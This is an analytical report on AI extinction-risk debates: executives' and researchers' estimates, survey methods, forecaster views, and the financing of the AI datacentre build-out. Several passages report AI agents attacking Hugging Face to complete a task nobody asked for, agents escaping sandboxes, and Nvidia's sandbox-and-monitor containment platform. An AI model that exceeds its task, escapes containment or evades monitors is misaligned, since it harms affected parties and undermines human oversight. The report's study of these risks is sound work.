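Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounds more like Altman than like Zuckerberg. On 22 November he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over AI a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and rejected a "handover" of society to AI (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Wang and Zuckerberg can agree on limiting self-improvement, but Wang is more alarmed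 by the industry's current path and thinks the whole industry has to change course.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Marc Andreessen

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expressed both concern and optimism about advanced AI in 2023. In February he said that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, and that people should begin with uses in which humans are unquestionably in charge. In June he said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, even quickly. He explained that the industrial revolution had come much too late to the part of the world where he grew up, and that he hoped AI would bring abundance to eight billion people.

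Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and joined Microsoft in 2024, takes the warnings seriously. His 2023 book *The Coming Wave* is about how hard it will be to contain AI and engineered biology, and in late 2025 he argued for a "humanist superintelligence" that stays within limits people set. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, rejects the warnings outright. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, arguing that AI is not alive and has no motives.

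For Amazon, Lovely quotes only the founder, Jeff Bezos, who called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018 and said in 2023 that AI was more likely to save people than destroy them. Andy Jassy, who now runs the company, may not share Bezos's views, and selling computing doesn't make him a sceptic. All these statements predate the Hugging Face breach, so they can't be used to judge whether it changed anyone's mind.

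### "Not grounded on science"

When Klein raised Hinton's estimate, Huang replied that the figure was "not grounded on science" and was not scientific just because a scientist had given it. He called the track record of people who predict doom "horrible" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). His examples included Hinton's prediction that AI would replace radiologists, who are in greater demand than before, according to 董, in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*.

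Huang is right that the number lacks evidence, and Hinton himself calls it a wild guess. But if nobody has the evidence to calculate the risk, they can't rule it out either. A claim of 0% needs even stronger evidence, because a one-in-a-thousand chance would make it false. People also take precautions against dangers they can't measure, as when a town sends an engineer to look at cracks in a dam without knowing whether its chance of failing is 2 or 10 percent.

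The track record deserves some weight, because a person who was badly wrong about radiologists may also be wrong about larger matters, particularly how fast things will happen. But forecasts of extinction can't build up a record of success, since no one would survive a correct one. A fairer test is whether the people who worry have predicted the smaller failures that should come first, such as AI agents escaping the systems meant to contain them. Events in 2026 counted against the sceptics on that test.

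### Intelligence without ambition

Huang told Klein that AI is software with an objective and has no will of its own. Andreessen makes the same point when he speaks of a category error. People want to dominate each other because evolution favoured ancestors who competed for food, mates and rank, but a chess program can beat every human without wanting anything. Even among people, the most intelligent are seldom the most eager to rule. Anyone who assumes that a superintelligent machine would seek power may be projecting human nature onto it.

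Those who defend the warnings usually accept all of this but reply that a system needs no wish to dominate to be dangerous. Stuart Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has no fear of death, but it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently capable one has a reason to prevent that. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a system could pursue them without valuing them for their own sake.

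LeCun's account of the Hugging Face breach fits this reply surprisingly well. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. Amodei emphasises that nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face. Both can be true if the agents were given a task and attacked Hugging Face to complete it without being told to, which would mean that agents can do harm without malice or ambition.

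The reply doesn't prove that capable AI will resist control. How strongly a system pursues such subgoals depends on its training, and developers may learn to build AI that drops any plan when told to. Andreessen and Huang have a good argument against the fear of malevolent robots, but a much weaker one against the fear that obedient software will take its task too far. Their argument doesn't address Altman and Brockman's fear that people will gradually hand over decisions to AI, which could also happen without the AI having any ambition.

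### Fixing faults as they appear

Huang compares AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. In 2016 Zuckerberg similarly argued that people built planes first and worked on flight safety afterwards, and that nobody would have built one if safety had come first. LeCun calls the recent incidents "totally preventable" and blames badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which companies test software.

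On 28 September Nvidia introduced a product based on this view, the Open Agent Safety Platform. Hong describes its two main parts. OpenShell confines agents to an isolated environment and restricts their access to files, networks and passwords. Sentry runs outside that environment on separate chips, monitors the agents, and can stop one within milliseconds if it tries to leave. An Nvidia vice president said the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face breach. That is a seller's claim about a past event, but the principle is sound, because a guard that runs on different hardware is harder for an agent to disable.

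Cars and planes became safe because engineers could study each crash, and each crash killed a limited number of people. This method fails if the first serious accident is too large to recover from. Engineers also need to know what correct behaviour is. Huang says Nvidia devotes 80 percent of its research and development to verification, but engineers can check a chip's design against a specification. Nobody can write a full specification for good behaviour in every situation an AI agent may meet, and Pachocki admits that OpenAI can't describe how its models work as a whole. Containment would still help, but customers want agents that can use their email and bank accounts, and each such permission weakens the containment.

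In practice, Huang's remedy is closer to Amodei's than either man's language suggests. According to 董, Huang estimates that AI laboratories spend about 80 percent of their effort on capabilities and 20 percent on safety evaluation, and he thinks the ratio should gradually flip. A laboratory with a fixed budget would then cut its spending on capabilities by three quarters, and few proposals for pacing AI development would slow it more. The two men disagree mainly about whether companies should make the change separately, under existing liability law, or together, with some relief from competition law. Huang finds it absurd that a company should need a legal exemption to control its own pace.

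### The harm that alarm can do

Both men also think the warnings are dangerous. Huang fears that young people will skip university because they expect AI to take the jobs they would train for. LeCun calls talk of extinction "incredibly destructive" for a frightened public. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence was a science-fiction term. He said that speculating about it in private was harmless, but that letting it dominate public discussion was very harmful.

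The strongest argument for rejecting the warnings is that if AI can help doctors diagnose diseases earlier and help cars avoid crashes, people will die in every year that fear delays it. Zuckerberg argued this in 2016, and Nadella's memory of growing up where industrial progress came late illustrates the harm of delay. Amodei can't easily dismiss the argument, since he hopes AI will cure most major diseases.

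A warning can cause harm and still be correct, as when a fire alarm empties a hospital. Whether the harm is justified depends on how likely the danger is, so this argument depends on one of the others. If the chance of extinction is zero, any delay does only harm. If it is 5 percent, a delay of a year or two that halved the risk would be very valuable, because people would still be alive to receive the delayed cures. Huang's worry about universities is also a prediction about human behaviour, and he holds it to a lower standard of evidence than he demands from Hinton.

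### Do sellers of computing dismiss the danger more often?

Huang sells chips, while the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, who warn of the danger, develop the models. People who sell computing may dismiss the danger because a slowdown would cost them money. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 percent on 14 September as investors reacted to the calls for a slower pace, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

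What a company sells only loosely predicts whether its leaders dismiss the warnings. Nvidia fits the pattern of computing suppliers dismissing them, but Microsoft is a large-scale cloud provider that employs Suleyman, and some of its executives signed the 2023 extinction statement. Google and Musk's company also sell computing, yet Hassabis and Musk both warn about the danger. Zuckerberg develops frontier models and opposes a coordinated slowdown. LeCun and Jordan dismiss the warnings too, but LeCun's start-up sells neither chips nor cloud services, and Jordan is an academic. There are too few people here, with statements from different years, to calculate a reliable rate of dismissal for each line of business.

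Commercial interest explains which responses to AI risk Huang accepts better than it explains why he rejects the warnings. Hong points out that Nvidia gains if AI development continues at full speed, but also if companies buy more chips to guard against rogue agents. Both interests favour taking safety seriously as an engineering problem and opposing remedies that reduce demand for computing, which is roughly what Huang does. Views about AI may also shape people's business choices, since those who fear it are more likely to found a company devoted to AI safety, and those who don't are more comfortable selling chips to anyone who wants them.

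A person's interest is a reason to check their claims more carefully, but it doesn't show that the claims are false. This applies equally to model developers, who have their own reasons to make AI sound powerful. Hinton has also made Huang's point that nobody can calculate the probability of doom, and its correctness doesn't depend on which of them makes it.

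## How do executives' estimates compare with those of researchers, forecasters and other business leaders?

Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 percent and Amodei's of 25 percent are well above the median AI researcher's estimate. They are closer to the mean of researchers' estimates, and lower than those of many people who work on AI safety. Trained forecasters give far lower estimates for extinction. These gaps come partly from real disagreement and partly from how the questions were worded and who chose to answer them.

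### What AI researchers said in 2022 and 2023

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Its 2022 survey received 738 responses from authors at two leading machine-learning conferences, according to the group's *FAQ* on its methods. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had recently published at six leading venues. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people responded, 15 percent of those they reached.

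Each participant in 2023 received one of three versions of a question about extinction, at random. In the most general version, participants estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, almost the same as in 2022 (5 and 15.7 percent). When the question was limited to the next 100 years, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent. When it was limited to disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 percent and the mean was 19.4 percent.

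These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them combined. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine. Changing the wording doubled the median, so we can learn very little from a five-point gap between two groups.

Nearly all participants also answered a question about what would follow if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome (the question's example was human extinction) was 5 percent, and the mean was 9 percent. About 38 percent of participants put the chance at 10 percent or more, and one in ten put it at 25 percent or more. Taken at face value, Musk's estimate would place him among the most worried two fifths of researchers, and Amodei's would place him among the most worried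 tenth.

About 68 percent of these researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Amodei and Musk have a similar mix of hope and fear.

### Why the mean is three times the median

The middle 90 percent of researchers' answers to the general extinction question ran from 0 to 70 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). That range is lopsided, extending 5 points below the median and 65 points above it.

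If ten imaginary researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 8, 20, 50 and 70 percent, their median and mean would match the real result. The median is 5 percent, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. The answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2 percent, and the two highest answers account for 120 of that total. Raising the highest answer from 70 to 100 percent would raise the mean to 19.2 percent but leave the median unchanged.

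The median better describes a typical researcher, but the mean makes more sense for someone who has no idea which of the ten to believe. If she gives each of them a one-in-ten chance of being right, her own estimate is the mean, 16.2 percent. However, a few careless answers can change the mean a lot.

Campaigners can also choose a third kind of summary, the share of people whose estimates reach some threshold. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction by AI, leads with the 48 percent of respondents in 2022 who saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. That is accurate, but it leaves out the drop to 38 percent a year later.

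### The researchers who didn't answer

About 85 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. If many sceptics did the same, the remaining answers would make the field look more worried than it is.

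AI Impacts can partly answer the concern that people worried about AI were more likely to take its survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Participants who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5 percent, and they are unlikely to have taken part to raise the alarm.

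It is harder to rule out an effect from sceptics like Dietterich, who look at the questions and leave. AI Impacts estimates that around 15 percent of those who see the questions leave without answering any. Even if all of them would have answered zero, the proportion giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance would fall only from 58 to 49 percent, and the median would be just under 5 percent. This calculation can't cover the much larger number who ignored the email, and nobody knows what they think.

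A University College London survey of 4,260 AI experts in summer 2024 seems to contradict these results. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI, while only 9 percent saw more risks. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds that only 3 percent named existential risk as their biggest worry. However, AI Impacts notes that the survey's response rate was just 4 percent.

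But the two sets of results are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked their three main concerns for the years to 2030, and only 27 percent chose even the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks. The small share naming extinction first is therefore weak evidence that researchers dismiss it.

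### Safety specialists

People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. The lowest answer was 5 percent, the same as the typical AI researcher's estimate in 2023.

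These 59 people were a biased sample of experts. Most people who devote a career to existential risk do so because they already believe it is large, and those who think it negligible have little reason to attend such a summit and are unlikely to be invited. The question also covered every cause of extinction, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently too. One put the chance of extinction itself below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which that person thought might not make the future bad.

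The audience at a public event can be an even more self-selected sample, because people who attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried than those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that used almost the same question as AI Impacts. Before the event began, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' mean.

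Because of selection, the specialists' median can't represent expert opinion in general, though they may still be right, since they have also spent the most time on the arguments. Amodei's estimate of 25 percent is typical among the specialists but unusual among machine-learning researchers.

### Trained forecasters

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. In a tournament whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Musk's lower figure of 10 percent is about 26 times the superforecasters' median.

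Superforecasters and experts largely agree that AI will do serious damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause a major harm by 2050 was 70 percent, slightly higher than the experts' 62 percent. Both groups thought first of cyberattacks and of errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. In the tournament, they disagreed about whether the damage could go as far as killing everyone.

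| Group | Outcome and period | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (tournament published in 2023) | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts (same tournament) | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers (2023) | The same outcome, without a time limit | 5% |
| Safety specialists (February 2026) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% |

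### Chief executives outside AI

At the Yale CEO Summit in June 2023, 42 percent of 119 chief executives surveyed said that AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. The respondents led companies of many kinds, including Walmart and Coca-Cola. A chief executive who put the chance at one in a thousand could truthfully agree that AI has this potential, so the result is not necessarily more alarming than what the researchers said. The 42 percent is a share of people, so it can't be compared with Amodei's 25 percent, which is a probability.

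A more recent survey of national security practitioners and policymakers comes closer to the choice that AI executives face. Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked them how much risk of catastrophe they would accept to keep the United States ahead in AI. The survey was for *AI and the Future of National Security*. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 percent thought the actual risk had already reached or passed the level they would accept.

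This shows that many people whose job is to care about American leadership think the race is too dangerous by their own standards. It doesn't measure how large they think the risk is, because someone who would accept 1 percent and expects 2 percent counts the same as someone who would accept 30 percent and expects 40 percent. The respondents answered before the summer's loss-of-control incidents.

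### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates differ partly because people are estimating different things. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a standard method of training AI with human feedback, gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in that period. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent refers to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That could include a collapse from which people recover, which the AI Impacts question excludes, so his view may be closer to the typical researcher's than it appears from the numbers alone.

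*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites a reported estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI that extinction is 70 percent likely within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because the estimate assumes that scenario, it is not an overall p(doom).

Knowledge may explain some of the remaining difference. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21 percent of the AI experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Russell's coffee-fetching robot. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning the arguments might make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to look for them. In the AI Impacts results, participants who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, which suggests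 that the effect is modest.

People are also bad at expressing small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question came with examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who believed the risk was one in a million would have rounded it to 0 or 1 percent, not 5. This is a persuasive defence of the median, but it doesn't show which way of asking brings out people's considered views.

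Such disagreements are hard to settle in the usual way, by checking who was right. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers came soon enough to score, but even if humanity survives to 2100, we will have learned almost nothing about whose estimate of extinction risk was better. A person who estimated the risk at 0.38 percent gave survival a probability of 99.62 percent, and a person who estimated it at 3 percent gave it 97 percent, so survival would favour the first estimate by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

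Forecasters try to avoid this problem by asking about the nearer future, but those questions can be hard to score too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, which of several descriptions of AI progress would best fit the world in 2030. There is no way to measure that directly, so panellists had to predict what share of the panel would choose each description. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute stopped presenting the answers as plain probabilities after critics objected. The average expert had expected 23 percent of panellists to choose rapid progress, which is different from thinking rapid progress was 23 percent likely.

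### How well the 2023 estimates have aged

Some of the researchers' other predictions have already proved wrong. In 2023 they expected AI to need about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, and it took about three. This doesn't mean they misjudged the danger, but the forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought a global AI catastrophe about five times as likely if progress was rapid as if it was slow. Many of the researchers would probably have given higher risk estimates in 2023 if they had known how fast AI would advance.

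AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but has described the results only as "coming soon". In November 2026, Kauk was still using the 2023 answers. He put the same question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10 percent. The models have learned from what people write about AI risk, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so their answers aren't an independent update.

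Researchers seem to have become more worried. In 2023, 35 percent said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent said faster progress would. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two surveys' questions differ, and a researcher could want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks without expecting extinction. Still, more researchers now agree with Amodei and Altman about pace than the 5 percent median would suggest.

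## How large is the datacentre build-out, and what keeps it going?

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, or roughly $2 billion a day. This is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so the 2026 plans would be an increase of up to about 80 percent.

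*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) collected the plans from the companies' earnings reports and calls. Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI business, expects to spend up to $88 billion more. The table also shows free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure.

| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
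| Amazon | $220 billion | −$42.4 billion over the 12 months to September |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | Negative in the third quarter |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Positive in the third quarter |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion in the third quarter |

Not all of this money goes into AI. Amazon's budget, up from $128 billion in 2025, also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). But AI accounts for most of the growth, which will probably continue. Several banks expect AI-related capital expenditure to reach $1 trillion in 2027, about 35 percent more than the four companies' total for 2026.

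The build-out can also be measured in gigawatts of electrical power, one of which is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Jensen Huang told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI datacentre cost $50 to $60 billion. At that price, the companies could build 12 to 15 gigawatts if they spent all $740 billion on AI datacentres. Amazon said in October 2025 that it had added 3.8 gigawatts in a year and would double its total capacity by 2027.

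The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that the world's datacentres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 percent of global consumption and equal to a constant draw of 47 gigawatts. The agency projected 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, or 108 gigawatts, but that was before the companies announced their 2026 budgets.

### What the $3 trillion of commitments includes

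By late October 2026, the four companies and Oracle had also signed contracts committing them to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg tally described in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Of this, $1.3 trillion is for future lease payments and $1.9 trillion is for orders of equipment, buildings, energy and other items. Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta has committed more than $800 billion.

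A purchase commitment is a signed promise to pay for something the supplier has not yet delivered. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) points out that it stays off the buyer's balance sheet until delivery and that companies count it in different ways. Adding the $3 trillion to annual capital expenditure would count some spending twice, because chips ordered for 2027 are a commitment now and capital expenditure when they arrive. Some payments fall due within months, while some of the leases run for 30 years.

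The total is too broad because it includes consumer devices at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. But it also leaves out existing leases and debt, and Microsoft's purchase figures date from June, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report.

In one quarter, Alphabet's spending commitments grew by more than its capital budget for the whole year. At the end of June, it had $707 billion in fixed or guaranteed commitments, mostly long-term supply agreements for computing equipment (Alphabet, 2026). Three months later it had $924.4 billion, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

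### Why the companies keep building

Customers want more computing power than the cloud companies can supply. Andy Jassy told investors in October that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers are "gobbling it up" almost as quickly. Revenue at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rose 39 percent in a year. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts the rise in Google Cloud's revenue at 103 percent.

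Both companies also have backlogs, which are revenue that customers have committed to but the company has not yet earned. Alphabet's is $567.7 billion, and AWS's is $578 billion according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's call. The companies have to keep building to fill these orders.

Demand can jump within weeks of the release of a better model, but a datacentre takes years to plan and build. Companies therefore order equipment long before they know how good the next models will be. Jassy expects there to be six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years, with most businesses using several. Customers who can switch so easily won't wait for a supplier that has run out of chips. Executives also fear that a competitor would take their place if they stopped first.

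These orders then become obligations. In June Alphabet had $85.2 billion of leases that had not yet begun, some of which it can't cancel for 26 years. Its energy contracts generally require it to pay for a minimum amount of electricity whether or not it uses any, and to pay substantial fees if it ends them early. Some of these contracts run until 2054. But Alphabet expects to fulfil most of its supply agreements by 2030, so it should be freer to change course after that.

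Part of the money circulates among chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers. A chip maker or cloud company invests in a developer, the developer pays for computing, and the cloud company buys more chips. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Amazon rents computing to Anthropic and also owns part of the company. It recorded $9.5 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic investments in one quarter of 2025 (Amazon, 2026).

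Alphabet has promised $20 billion to an unnamed private company if the company meets operational and financial milestones by 2030. Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion in guarantees for other companies' datacentres and power equipment, so it may have to pay if the tenants can't.

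When suppliers finance their customers, demand looks more independent than it is. If investors lost faith in the AI developers, the developers would rent less computing, the cloud companies would buy fewer chips, and the companies' stakes in one another would lose value at the same time. Still, the chips and buildings are real, and a supplier can have good reasons to finance its customers.

Investors press companies both to limit spending and to keep growing. Kataria (2026), in *Alphabet postQ*, reported that Alphabet's shares dipped in July because of its heavy spending, even though revenue had beaten expectations. The shares plunged in October after Alphabet reported weaker growth than analysts had expected and burned through more cash. An executive who cuts spending to calm investors about cash may therefore disappoint them with slower growth a year or two later.

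Shareholders have less power to object at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. They can sell their shares but can't outvote him. The company plans to issue non-voting shares from January 2027 to support investment while preserving this voting structure, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

Governments also support the build-out. In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large datacentres. The same month, Congress let companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers from their taxable profit in the first year. At the federal rate of 21 percent, a profitable company that buys $10 billion of servers saves $2.1 billion in tax that year, instead of $420 million a year for five years. The total saving is the same, but the company has the cash sooner and can spend it on more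 servers. Many American states also exempt datacentre equipment from sales tax.

### What a six-month delay costs

Long contracts change how much it costs an AI developer to delay a model over safety concerns. A hypothetical developer has leased a datacentre for 15 years at $350 million a month and agreed to buy at least $50 million of electricity a month. It expects a new model to bring in $500 million a month and cost another $50 million a month to run. Then its safety team finds a worrying fault and asks for a six-month delay.

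The six-month delay costs the developer $3 billion in revenue and saves $0.3 billion in running costs, leaving the developer $2.7 billion worse off. During the delay, it still has to pay $2.4 billion for the building and the electricity. If it could have cancelled those payments, the same safety decision would have cost only $0.3 billion, a ninth as much.

The developer could reduce the cost of the delay. While computing is scarce, it could sublet the datacentre. If it recovered 80 percent of its fixed payments, the delay would cost about $0.8 billion. The tenant might be a competitor training its own model, though. The developer could also use the chips to run older models or to test the new one more thoroughly. The contracts require it to pay for computing power, but not to release a particular model. Lock-in therefore gives developers a strong reason to keep datacentres busy, but less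 reason to take risks with the most capable systems.

### What executives tell investors

Sundar Pichai gave the best-known justification for the spending on an earnings call in July 2024, before the current budgets were set. He said that for Google the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, because the company could still find uses for the infrastructure if it built too much. Zuckerberg argued similarly in September 2025 that it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that the greater risk was building too slowly and being out of position when superintelligence arrived.

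This makes sense as business reasoning. Suppose a company would waste $50 billion if it built too much and lose $200 billion in future profits if it built too little. It should build even if overbuilding is three times as likely as underbuilding, since 3 × 50 is less than 200.

In 2026 executives made much the same case, with more revenue to point to. Jassy called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, said Amazon has to invest to keep its lead, and expected spending to rise significantly in 2027. He believes AWS could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Its current revenue rate is $184 billion a year, so it would have to grow by about 40 percent a year to reach $1 trillion in five years, or 18 percent a year to do so in ten.

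Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said the company would "continue investing aggressively" in its core business and new AI projects. In Meta's October results, Zuckerberg said, "Our investments are paying off" (Meta, 2026). In July's *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) emphasised growth in search, YouTube and cloud computing.

These executives compare two commercial risks, idle chips and lost customers. Their comparison does not include the chance that AI causes mass death or escapes human control. Most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe own few or no shares in these companies, so a calculation of shareholder returns leaves out most of the harm. Including it could reverse the conclusion. In the example above, a 1 percent chance that the extra datacentres contribute to $20 trillion of damage would add $200 billion to the expected cost of building, enough to outweigh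 the case for it.

An executive's silence about catastrophe on an earnings call is poor evidence of what they privately believe, because the calls are meant for investors, and analysts mostly ask about returns. Alphabet did warn investors, in the October filing that disclosed its $924.4 billion of commitments, that Google's AI agents have sometimes done things in testing that nobody asked them to do.

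### Is the build-out a bubble?

A bubble is a wave of investment that later income can't justify. The case that AI datacentres are one starts with accounting. When a company buys a server, it spreads the cost over the server's expected life, so the expense reduces its profits gradually. This is called depreciation. Lair (2026) argues in *Big Tech Spent Over $1 Trillion on AI* that the main effect on profits is therefore still to come. Companies generally start to depreciate equipment only when they put it to use, and in June Alphabet owned $122.8 billion of assets not yet in service, up from $78.6 billion six months earlier.

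Reported profits depend on how long a company expects its servers to last. A company that buys $30 billion of servers and expects them to last six years records a cost of $5 billion a year. If better chips make the servers obsolete after three years, the true cost was $10 billion a year, and the company overstated its profits.

Critics also point to the circular financing and to growing debt. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that heavy borrowing by technology companies could raise the cost of capital for other businesses, and that a downturn in the technology industry could spread through the economy. Investors are nervous too. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of the spending and partly because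 of a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel.

The cloud companies are already making money from their datacentres. Google Cloud's quarterly operating income roughly tripled in a year, from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, and AWS's rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. These profits are after depreciation on the equipment in use. The biggest builders also have large, profitable businesses in advertising, software and retail, unlike most of the start-ups that failed in the dot-com crash.

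This reply is strong against the claim that nobody wants the computing power, but weaker against the worry that spending has outgrown income. In the year to September, Amazon's cash from operations rose by $37.6 billion from the year before, while its purchases of property and equipment, net of sales and incentives, rose by $94.8 billion. For the investment to pay off, strong demand has to last for years, and one very good year doesn't show that it will. A company is in the weakest position if its leases run for decades while its customers' contracts last only a few years.

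A crash would slow construction without anyone deciding that AI was too dangerous, but it would not necessarily make AI safer. After the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, the new owners of bankrupt companies' fibre-optic cables sold capacity cheaply. Chips age much faster than cables, but a glut could still make computing cheaper for a few years for everyone, including people who want to misuse it.

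### Power, chips and cash

Companies can't always build datacentres as fast as they want, partly because electricity is hard to obtain quickly. Power plants and grid connections take years, and some equipment has long waiting lists. In March 2026 Alphabet paid $5.9 billion for Intersect, a renewable energy developer, to get power and datacentres sooner. Alphabet also guarantees payments for equipment that its energy suppliers must order far in advance. Local resistance can delay a site further.

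Chips are scarce for a similar reason, since a finished processor depends on many suppliers. Intel said in October that shortages of memory, packaging (the step that joins chips into a working unit) and other components had held back its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). When buyers spend more, the prices of these parts rise at once, but the supply grows only after suppliers build more factories.

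These companies used to have little trouble finding cash. Microsoft still generated almost $183 billion from its operations in its latest financial year, but Alphabet's capital spending now exceeds the cash it generates. Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $49 billion to $101 billion in the first half of 2026, and some of its new sterling bonds aren't due until 2126. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative before that of the other large companies, and Oracle expects it to be positive again in 2028. Until then, it plans to have suppliers finance equipment and customers pay in advance.

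## Why is it hard for one company to slow down alone?

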